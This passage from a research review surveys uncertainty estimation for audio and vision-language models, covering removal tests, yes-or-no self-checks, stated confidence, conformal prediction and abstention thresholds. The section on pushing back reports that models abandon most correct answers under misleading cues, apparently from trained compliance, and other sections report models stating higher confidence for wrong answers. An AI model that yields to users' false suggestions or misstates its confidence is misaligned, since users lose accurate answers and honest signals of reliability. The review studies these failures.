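Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC was 0.73 for unexplained entropy, 0.68 for weighted support and 0.59 for the L2 score. The probability of the top option scored 0.74 without the extra run with silence, so comparing against silence brought no overall benefit. The exception was SAKURA, where weighted support averaged 0.77 and top probability 0.72.

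Language priors can explain this pattern. The results of Foo and colleagues imply that 46 to 58 per cent of audio-language models' correct answers stay correct without the recording, depending on the benchmark. Weighted support makes many of these answers look uncertain. It should work best when the text reveals little about the answer. This seems to be true of SAKURA, where the usual uncertainty scores were close to chance once the recording was removed.

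Silence is also an imperfect substitute for missing audio. Earlier work had found that it can itself affect a model's output, so Foo and colleagues left the recording out altogether. Muting only part of a recording would often leave enough to answer the question, because about 96 per cent of the questions that models answered correctly only with audio could be answered from at least one fragment of the recording.

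### Removal tests for users who see only text

Someone without token probabilities can still compare the answers a model gives with and without the evidence. Grace and Wang tested a simple version of this comparison on free answers by measuring the share of content words that the two answers had in common. A high overlap is supposed to indicate that the model did not use the recording. The mean AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and 11 of the 16 results were below 0.5.

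The worst results, 0.24 to 0.49, came from AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the recording. A model that correctly declines to answer such a question will probably also decline without the recording, and because the two responses match, the correct one looks unreliable.

A comparison with a blank image worked somewhat better for left-right questions. Cui and colleagues found that 93 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's wrong answers matched the answer it gave with a blank image, compared with 63 per cent of its right answers. For the 7B version, the figures were 66 and 50 per cent. Used to detect errors, these matches would have AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.58, below the mirror flip's 0.73 and 0.67 on the same questions. For InternVL3-2B, wrong answers were no more likely than right ones to match the blank-image answer. In this small comparison, altering the evidence was more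 informative than removing it, and each test took one extra call.

A black-box user could also approximate the probability-based scores by sampling answers with and without the evidence. With ten samples for each condition, this would take twenty calls instead of the two needed with grey-box access.

### What happens to uncertainty when the recording is missing

Grace and Wang also studied the uncertainty scores by removing either the recording or the question while keeping the answer options. They measured how well the usual scores identified errors in the new answers. The figures below are averages over four models and five benchmarks.

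| Measure | Full input | No question | No recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.7% | 54.2% | 39.9% |
| AUROC of first-token entropy | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.634 |
| AUROC of ten samples | 0.708 | 0.698 | 0.614 |
| Average entropy of ten samples | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Across these two scores and the top option's probability, removing the recording lowered the AUROC by 0.101 on average, while removing the question lowered it by only 0.010. The question matters little, probably because the options often reveal what it was. If the recording contains barking and the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can choose between them without the question.

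When the audio was removed, the AUROC of first-token entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on SAKURA but only from 0.65 to 0.63 on AQUA-Bench, perhaps because models can recognise some unanswerable questions from the text alone. Grace and Wang conclude that uncertainty depends much more on the audio than on the question. However, part of the drop in AUROC occurs because more of the right answers are lucky guesses without the recording, and no score can separate lucky guesses from wrong answers.

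The average entropy shows more directly whether the models respond to missing evidence. Removing the recording raised it only from 0.54 to 0.67, and 0.67 is at most about half the entropy of a random choice among four options. A user who accidentally sends an empty recording could therefore still get an answer that looks fairly certain.

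## Can the model be asked how sure it is?

Asking a model how sure it is takes one short request and no altered images or recordings. The request can take several forms, and the replies need not agree with each other:

- The model can state a percentage along with its answer, such as "willow tit, 80 per cent".
- It can express doubt in ordinary words, as in "probably a willow tit".
- It can check an answer it has already given by replying yes or no to a question such as "Is the above answer correct?"

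Hedging words have to be turned into numbers before they can be used to rank answers. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers to each question, had a second language model score the doubt expressed in them, and averaged the scores. Across three text models and three sets of trivia questions, this average had a mean AUROC of 0.67, the same as semantic entropy. A formula trained on labelled answers to combine the two measures reached 0.72, so the hedges evidently added some information beyond the variation between answers.

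### The yes-or-no check

The usual score from a yes-or-no check is called P(True). Kuan and colleagues give the model the recording, the question and its own answer, ask whether the audio supports that answer, and allow only "true" or "false" as a reply. The score is

P(True) = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

where p is the probability of each token. If "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Welch and colleagues do the same with "yes" and "no".

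The score uses token probabilities, so it requires grey-box access. A user with strict black-box access has to repeat the check and count the "yes" replies, which loses information. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.7 for every wrong one. These probabilities would rank the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. One reply per answer would give only 0.60, and counting the yeses among ten replies would give 0.87. Ten checks also take about as much compute as ten sampled answers, especially if the model reasons before each reply.

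### Results that depend on the model and the prompt

In the audio study by Kuan and colleagues, P(True) averaged 0.74 on the four general listening benchmarks, almost the same as discrete semantic entropy from ten samples. On the two benchmarks with unanswerable or misleading questions, Audio Flamingo 3 had both the highest and lowest P(True) scores, 0.89 on AQUA-Bench and 0.44 on Audio-Hallucination.

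Grace and Wang followed the same method but got much lower results. Across the eight general-listening cases that both studies cover, the check averaged 0.72 in the first study and 0.58 in the second. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, the results were 0.82 and 0.58. Repeated sampling gave similar results in both studies for these cases, so the models and questions are unlikely to be the cause of the gap. The wording of the check, or how the software reads the two tokens, may matter more.

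Grace and Wang also asked the model directly whether the audio supported the answer. The AUROCs below are for AQUA-Bench, which includes questions that cannot be answered from the recording.

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.910 | 0.718 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.829 | 0.378 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.575 | 0.639 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.270 | 0.281 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rate wrong answers as less uncertain than right ones. At 0.270, a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one only 27 per cent of the time. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.730, but a user would need questions with known answers to discover this. The same reversal would lower Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's multiple-choice result from 0.910 to 0.090. For Audio Flamingo 3, removing the answer options changes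 whether the score needs reversing.

The wording of the check may explain part of this. If a model correctly responds that a question has no answer, the check "Does the audio support this?" is ambiguous. One model may answer yes because the recording doesn't settle the question, and another may answer no because nothing in the recording states the answer.

Three leading commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, also stated higher confidence on average for wrong answers than for right ones in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), although this evidence comes from a narrow text task. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12 between confidence and correctness. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed close to its mean of 88 per cent, so it gave almost no indication of which answers were right.

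### Checking an answer after reasoning

Reasoning makes the answer's token probabilities much less useful, but its effect on the yes-or-no check is mixed. Welch and colleagues report these prediction rejection ratios for the check with two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Trained" is the 8B version that developers trained to reason.

| Questions | 8B, direct | 8B, prompted reasoning | 8B, trained | 32B, direct | 32B, prompted reasoning |
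|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.711 |
| OK-VQA | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.190 | 0.358 | 0.391 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.380 | 0.409 | 0.112 | 0.459 | 0.305 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 | 0.770 | 0.319 |

Across the four models prompted to reason, the ratio rose in 6 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and 3 of those 6 were on MathVista. In these tests, the models also reasoned before answering yes or no.

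Even where reasoning made the check worse, it usually made mean token entropy even worse. The check beat mean token entropy in only 3 of the 16 combinations when the models answered directly, but in 14 when they reasoned. This may be because the check shows the model its answer without the reasoning that led to it, so the model isn't just continuing its own argument.

With prompted reasoning, the check also beat agreement between ten samples in 7 of the 16 combinations. The largest of these leads on a reasoning task was 0.711 to 0.501, for the 32B model on MathVista. But for the reasoning-trained model, agreement did far better on every dataset except pets. That result is probably more relevant to today's commercial models, since most of them are also trained to reason.

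### Stated percentages and token probabilities

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in five open vision-language models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered six sets of multiple-choice questions and was told to output an option label and a probability for every option. Token confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options added up to 1. Here are the AUROCs averaged over four of the open models.

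| Questions | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| MMBench | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| AI2D | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| ConBench | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MMStar | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Token confidence did much better than stated confidence on five of the six sets. For GPT-4o, stated confidence scored 0.13 to 0.22 lower than token confidence on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench. The exception was MMMU-Pro, the expert-level set, where stated confidence did better for all four models. In the audio tests, sampling several answers did nearly as well as using token probabilities, so a user without access to those probabilities may do better to sample than to ask the model for a percentage.

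Some of the numbers may be unreliable. If a model left out its confidence, Dang and colleagues recorded 50 per cent. They describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as severely overconfident on MMBench, with a calibration error of 0.38. But their figures imply that it answered about 88 per cent of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of that error. The rest must come from correct answers with low recorded confidence, which the default of 50 could easily produce. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, GPT-4o's results imply an accuracy of about 21 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the small open model MiniCPM-V-2.6, which suggests a problem with formatting or scoring.

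The paper's proposed correction combines five quantities: token confidence, stated confidence, how closely the two match, the top option's lead over the next one, and the entropy over the options. A logistic formula, fitted on questions with known answers, converts them into a probability that the model's answer is right. None of its weights can be negative, so stronger evidence of confidence never lowers the result. A final shift makes the average confidence match the model's accuracy.

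This mainly improves calibration. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, the calibration error fell from 0.42 for stated confidence alone to 0.02, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.60. On MMBench, the open models' AUROCs were within 0.005 of the better of the two original scores. The method needs token probabilities, so someone who sees only the model's text can't use it.

### What changes the stated number

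A model that bases its stated confidence on its reasoning should report lower confidence when that reasoning runs into trouble. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this with Qwen3-VL-4B. They measured the model's confidence just before phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" in its reasoning, and again at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two values differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5 per cent of cases, and confidence did not generally fall. When the researchers hid increasing amounts of the reasoning and answer, confidence dropped slightly, then rose again once everything was hidden.

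The number could still be meaningful, because the model had the image and the question and could have based its confidence on how difficult they looked. But stated confidence doesn't always respond properly to the image either. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or heavy compression. As the damage got worse, calibration error rose and the models remained overconfident.

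*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence in text models was a much better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. High stated confidence may therefore mean that the model is ready to commit to its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Stated confidence can still work well. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two text models 100 trivia questions, and stated confidence achieved AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three extra samples scored only 0.765 and 0.790. These values are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight errors. Rewording the request for confidence, while keeping the answer fixed, changed stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average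 and, with a threshold of 0.8, reversed 4 to 9 per cent of the decisions to accept or reject an answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the tone of a prompt can raise stated confidence without making it more reliable. Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore keep the exact wording they tested.

### Pushing back

A user can also challenge an answer and see whether the model keeps it. In *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, Dang, Gao and colleagues (2025) recorded twelve open models' answers to questions from nine datasets, then added a single misleading cue. Some cues suggested a false answer outright, and others gave context that contradicted the correct answer. The models abandoned 65 per cent of their correct answers.

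That makes a single cue of this kind a poor way to detect errors. If right answers change 65 per cent of the time, the AUROC can't exceed 0.675 on average, even if every wrong answer changes. If 85 per cent of wrong answers changed, it would be 0.60. A milder challenge, such as "Are you sure?", might overturn fewer right answers and so make wrong ones easier to detect, but the 65 per cent figure doesn't cover that case.

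A model may change its answer because it was unsure, or because its training taught it to go along with the user. One fine-tuning experiment suggests that compliance plays a large part. The researchers built a benchmark from the questions on which models were easiest to mislead. Before fine-tuning, the average rates of misled answers were above 67 per cent for explicit cues and above 80 per cent for contextual ones. After the open models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, the rates fell to 7 and 33 per cent, while accuracy on standard benchmarks rose slightly. The training probably taught the models to resist misleading instructions, since 2,000 examples are unlikely to have filled many gaps in their knowledge.

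Suggesting different wrong answers could separate doubt from compliance. Suppose a model answers "willow tit" and occasionally answers "marsh tit" when asked again. If it is unsure only between these two, it should accept "marsh tit" more readily than "robin". If it accepts both equally readily, a changed answer is little evidence of how uncertain it was originally. Repeating the question in a new conversation, without the suggestion, would provide a baseline.

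Pressure can also move different measures of confidence in opposite directions. In one follow-up test in *Not One Belief* (2026), which used the text model Qwen2.5-7B, pressure raised the answer's token probability without raising the model's stated confidence in 172 of 200 cases. Other models showed different patterns.

Even a genuine uncertainty score can lead a model to make its answers worse. Grace and Wang showed audio models their earlier answers with one of their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise. Accuracy dropped by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 points when the models reasoned before revising. An uncertainty score can still help decide which answers to send elsewhere, even if the model cannot use it to correct them.

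### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can train models to give better confidence estimates. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a vision-language model to state one confidence for its description of the image and another for its reasoning. It combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45.

Good calibration after such training doesn't show that the model is assessing the individual answer. Yang and colleagues replaced the image description in the model's output with a different one and measured how far the distribution of its stated confidence moved. It barely moved in about 40 per cent of cases for the original Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 82 to 90 per cent for the version trained with VL-Calibration. An 8B version had a calibration error of only 0.081, but a model could achieve that partly by learning how often it is right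 on each kind of question.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open text models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The estimate came from a small component attached to the model's internals, not from a number in its text. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data.

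The researchers then compared the estimates with output consistency, defined as

1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy over the M options. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. If a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

The trained estimates followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but followed consistency more closely on questions further from it. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions from held-out topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high estimates both for questions it reliably got right and for many it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Models trained on arithmetic went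 back to following consistency on science and medical questions.

Outside familiar subjects, a trained estimate may therefore give a user in one step roughly what they could learn by sampling many answers, and it may miss the same confident errors. Yax and colleagues tested only small text models that answered without reasoning, so it is unclear whether larger models or models that use images and sound would learn to detect more of these errors.

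## Are the scores good enough to decide when a model should abstain?

To turn an uncertainty score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. The usual way is to run the system on questions with known answers, sort its answers by uncertainty, and record the coverage and error rate at each threshold.

As an invented example, suppose a model names the bird in 1,000 photographs and gets 700 right, and each answer has one of four uncertainty levels.

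| The system answers when uncertainty is | Answers given | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Medium or lower | 880 | 210 | 24% |
| Low or very low | 710 | 120 | 17% |
| Very low | 480 | 60 | 12.5% |

This score has an AUROC of 0.77, which would be a good result in most of the tests above. But even if the system declines more than half of the questions, one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. The 60 errors in the last row are confident ones, and there is no stricter threshold that would remove them.

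The error rate also depends on how accurate the model is without abstention. If the model got 950 of the 1,000 right and the score separated right from wrong answers equally well, with the same AUROC of 0.77, the strictest threshold would leave 10 errors in 580 answers, or 1.7 per cent.

The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with abstaining. If a wrong answer is five times as bad as asking an ornithologist, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 20 per cent. In the example, that means answering only at very low uncertainty, because 60 of the 230 answers at the next level (26 per cent) are wrong. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the system should not answer at all.

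A threshold chosen on few examples may perform worse in use than it did on those examples. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be between 2 and 11 per cent. Some methods therefore set the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN as one of them. If the threshold is fixed in advance, a tester needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, or 93 with one, to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

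### A threshold on Gemini

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, applied thresholds to the stated confidence of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With almost no abstention, 23.6 per cent of the answers were wrong. One threshold reduced this to 9.4 per cent, with 63.7 per cent of the questions still answered. It removed about 52 of 70 errors, along with about 53 right answers.

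Ortiz then cut the number of video frames from about 18 to 6. The median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence. More encouragingly, the same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9 per cent. Coverage fell to 53.7 per cent, so the model's confidence must have dropped on some of the questions that had become harder. A third of the questions were about things visible in a single frame, so removing frames should have had little effect on confidence for those.

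Ortiz ignored the model's own decisions to abstain and used only the threshold. *TRAPSBench* (2026) gives an example of a model making these decisions wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "I don't know" to an answerable question about which face of a die landed upwards in a video, then confidently answered "Blue" when the question was unanswerable.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of accepting or rejecting one, and it guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

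1. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1, and collect n questions with known answers. These are the calibration set.
2. Score how poorly the model's output fits each correct answer. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new question, calculate the score of every option and keep those at or below the cut-off.

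With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a photograph where the model gives "willow tit" 0.60, "marsh tit" 0.30 and "coal tit" 0.10, the set contains willow tit and marsh tit. If the model gives "willow tit" 0.95, the set contains only that species.

If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that all orderings of the 100 questions are equally likely, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model gets larger sets.

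The argument fails if the new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions, for example if professionals took the calibration photographs but users send blurred phone photos. It also doesn't help when the correct answer is not among the options.

Even with exchangeable data, the 90 per cent is an average. If four fifths of the photographs are easy, sets could contain the right answer for 98 per cent of the easy ones and only 58 per cent of the hard ones, and still average 90 per cent. The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a system answers only when the set has a single option, which happens for 400 of 1,000 questions. If 80 of the 100 sets that miss the right answer are among those 400, a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong.

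Conformal prediction does not require token probabilities, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a method designed for models that do not expose them. A user could replace each option's probability with its share of ten sampled answers. But if confident errors kept the correct option out of all ten samples on more than about a tenth of the calibration questions, the cut-off would be 1 and the sets would be useless because each would contain every option.

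### Set sizes for 18 vision-language models

Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied conformal prediction to 18 open and closed vision-language models on six multiple-choice datasets. They used half of each dataset for calibration and aimed for 90 per cent coverage, meaning that 90 per cent of the prediction sets should contain the right answer. The table shows the average set sizes for two of the models, using the simple score described above.

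| Questions | Options | InternVL3-8B: accuracy | InternVL3-8B: set size | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | GPT-4o mini: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | up to 5 | 90.4% | 1.0 | 71.5% | 1.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | up to 6 | 81.8% | 1.3 | 68.2% | 2.2 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | up to 5 | 58.1% | 2.5 | 52.8% | 3.0 |
| WorldMedQA-V (medicine) | up to 6 | 49.9% | 3.5 | 58.2% | 3.1 |
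| MathVision (mathematics) | up to 6 | 30.0% | 4.0 | 24.4% | 4.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (harder MMMU) | up to 10 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 26.0% | 8.0 |

On the hard questions, the sets are too large to be very useful. A user who gets back seven of ten options learns little except that the model is uncertain.

Azad and colleagues found that more accurate models had smaller sets. Set size depends on accuracy as well as on the quality of the uncertainty score, so this finding does not support their conclusion that more knowledgeable models are also better at estimating their own uncertainty. A model that is right more than 90 per cent of the time can reach the target with one option per set, even if its uncertainty score does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy alone may explain InternVL3-8B's result on ScienceQA.

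Average coverage was 90 to 93 per cent for each of the 16 models with token probabilities, but some individual results were lower. Molmo-7B-D reached only 84 to 88 per cent on MathVision, depending on the scoring rule. Calibrating on one dataset and testing on another barely changed the average, but calibrating on MMMU-Pro gave only 83 per cent coverage on both MMMU and the medical questions.

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not return token probabilities, so Azad and colleagues asked them to state a likelihood for each option instead. To check this substitute, they compared it with the real token probabilities of GPT-4o mini. The average correlation was only 0.29, and on MMMU-Pro it was 0.04, though they describe the agreement as moderate to strong.

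The published results from this substitute also appear to contain an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an accuracy of 73 per cent and a set size of 2.98 on all six datasets, and GPT-4o mini's figures don't change between datasets either. Real measurements on such different questions would differ, so these results are weak evidence of how well conformal prediction works on closed models.

### Medical images

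In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clinician could use uncertainty scores to decide which answers to distrust. They ran 11 open vision-language models and GPT-4.1 mini on 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight types of medical image. Two of the open models, both versions of MedGemma, were built for medicine.

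Of the eight uncertainty scores, three used token probabilities, two used agreement between ten sampled answers, two measured how far apart the sampled answers were in meaning, and one combined the samples with their probabilities. The simplest score, the probability of the chosen option's letter, was among the best at ranking errors for 11 of the 12 models. Its average AUROC across all 12 was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for semantic entropy from ten samples.

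| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, option probability | AUROC, ten samples | Accuracy when "none" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.658 | 31.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.572 | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 0.636 | 0.609 | 9.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.551 | 0.562 | 11.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 6.4% |

The scores were usually weakest where the models made the most errors. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they worked best on MRI scans, where its accuracy was 69 per cent. On endoscopy and histopathology images, its accuracy was 32 to 34 per cent, and no score had an AUROC much above 0.60. This may be partly because more of the right answers are lucky guesses when accuracy is this low. Molmo-7B was an exception, as its option probability separated right answers from wrong ones better on the image types where accuracy was lower.

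For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy dropped by 12 to 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell by 32.7 points and the calibration error of semantic entropy rose by 33.0, as would happen if the model's confidence had not changed. Agreement between samples reflected the drop in accuracy better for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Its accuracy fell by 15.6 points but the calibration error rose by only 2.5, so its answers had probably become less consistent.

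Uncertainty on the original question helped predict which right answers would change. When the researchers added "None of the options is correct" but left the correct option in place, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed about a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones. The option probability from the original question predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.80. When "none" replaced the correct option, the AUROC was 0.65. For GPT-4.1 mini, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.63 with option probability, and 0.67 and 0.56 with semantic entropy from ten samples.

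A hospital could therefore use these scores to find questions on which a model is easily thrown off, but not to catch its errors reliably. The evidence comes from fairly weak models and from multiple-choice questions, which clinicians rarely face. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but the "none" test suggests that a hospital could not tell from the model's accuracy on ordinary questions whether it would notice that the correct answer was missing.

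### Sending uncertain questions to slower reasoning

Instead of having the model abstain on uncertain audio questions, Kuan and colleagues tried a slower procedure in which the same model first described the recording and then reasoned step by step. They kept the model's direct answer when the uncertainty score was 0.25 or less.

They report that small changes to this threshold made little difference. That would be expected if the score was discrete semantic entropy from ten samples, which is 0 when all the samples agree and at least 0.33 when they don't. Any threshold between those values sends the same questions to the slower procedure.

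| Model and benchmark | Direct answers | Reasoning on every question | Reasoning on uncertain questions | Tokens used, compared with reasoning on every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAU | 71% | 75% | 76% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, SAKURA | 70% | 77% | 75% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMSU | 62% | 63% | 62% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MMAR | 59% | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75% | 65% | 74% | 24% |
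| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 56% | 47% | 53% | 47% |

Routing can raise accuracy only if reasoning corrects more of the uncertain answers than it makes wrong. On MMAU, reasoning did so for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which gained five points. On MMAR, reasoning lowered accuracy for all three models tested, and routing did worse than direct answers every time.

The uncertainty score was still somewhat useful on MMAR. Reasoning about every question lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by five points, while reasoning only about the uncertain ones lowered it by one, so most of the loss came from questions that the threshold had not marked as uncertain. Operators should compare direct answering with reasoning on labelled uncertain questions before routing such questions to reasoning, since a fallback that helps on one benchmark can lower accuracy on another.

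### How many calls each method takes

The table shows roughly how many calls each method adds to the one that produces the answer.

| Method | Extra calls with token probabilities | Extra calls with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | 0 | Not possible |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no check | 1 | About 10 |
| Comparison with a blank image or silence | 1 | About 20 |
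| Repeated sampling | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Answers to ten noisy copies of the image | 10 | 10 |
| FESTA | 8 to 120 | 8 to 120 |

Some methods also need a second model to compare the answers or rewrite the questions. Each extra call means paying again to process the image or recording and to generate any reasoning. With FESTA, the smallest sets of samples are usually enough.

Stated confidence, which needs no extra calls, may work better on strong models than the earlier results suggest. Wang and Zhang tested a version in which the model lists several candidate answers, including "None of the above", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. On three sets of open-ended text questions, none with images or sound, this method had an average AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-5-mini with a single call, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy from five samples. Across all four models tested, the averages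 were 0.77 and 0.76. Averaging the probabilities from five such lists raised the four-model average to 0.83 but did not help GPT-5-mini.

### Tests on leading closed models

The most direct multimodal evidence on recent closed models comes from Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro screenshots with instructions and asked where to click. They could apply eight uncertainty methods to these models and 27 to four open models.

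Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each model and dataset, then calculated the rank correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the open models, the correlation averaged 0.71 over all pairs of results. Between open and closed models, it averaged only 0.08 on the eight shared methods. Knowing which method works best on an open model therefore barely helped in choosing one for a closed model. They recommend comparing the methods again on the model that will be used.

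Stated confidence did very well in some of these tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one version of this method reached an AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2, an easy set of screenshots, and another reached 0.856 on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro. A different method was best for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro.

The accuracy figures are a reason for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each clicked correctly on only 45 per cent of ScreenSpot-V2, while the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B clicked correctly on 88 per cent. Many of the closed models' misses may have come from the way they report coordinates, not from misreading the screen. A score that detects misplaced coordinates would get a high AUROC here but might not detect wrong answers to questions about pictures.

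The researchers also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click that should contain the centre of the target. A good uncertainty score cut the radius of the circles by 40 to 60 per cent, but the circles could miss the centre more often when the calibration data or the model's interface differed from those in use. Commercial providers change their models and interfaces often, so an operator would have to repeat the calibration after each change.
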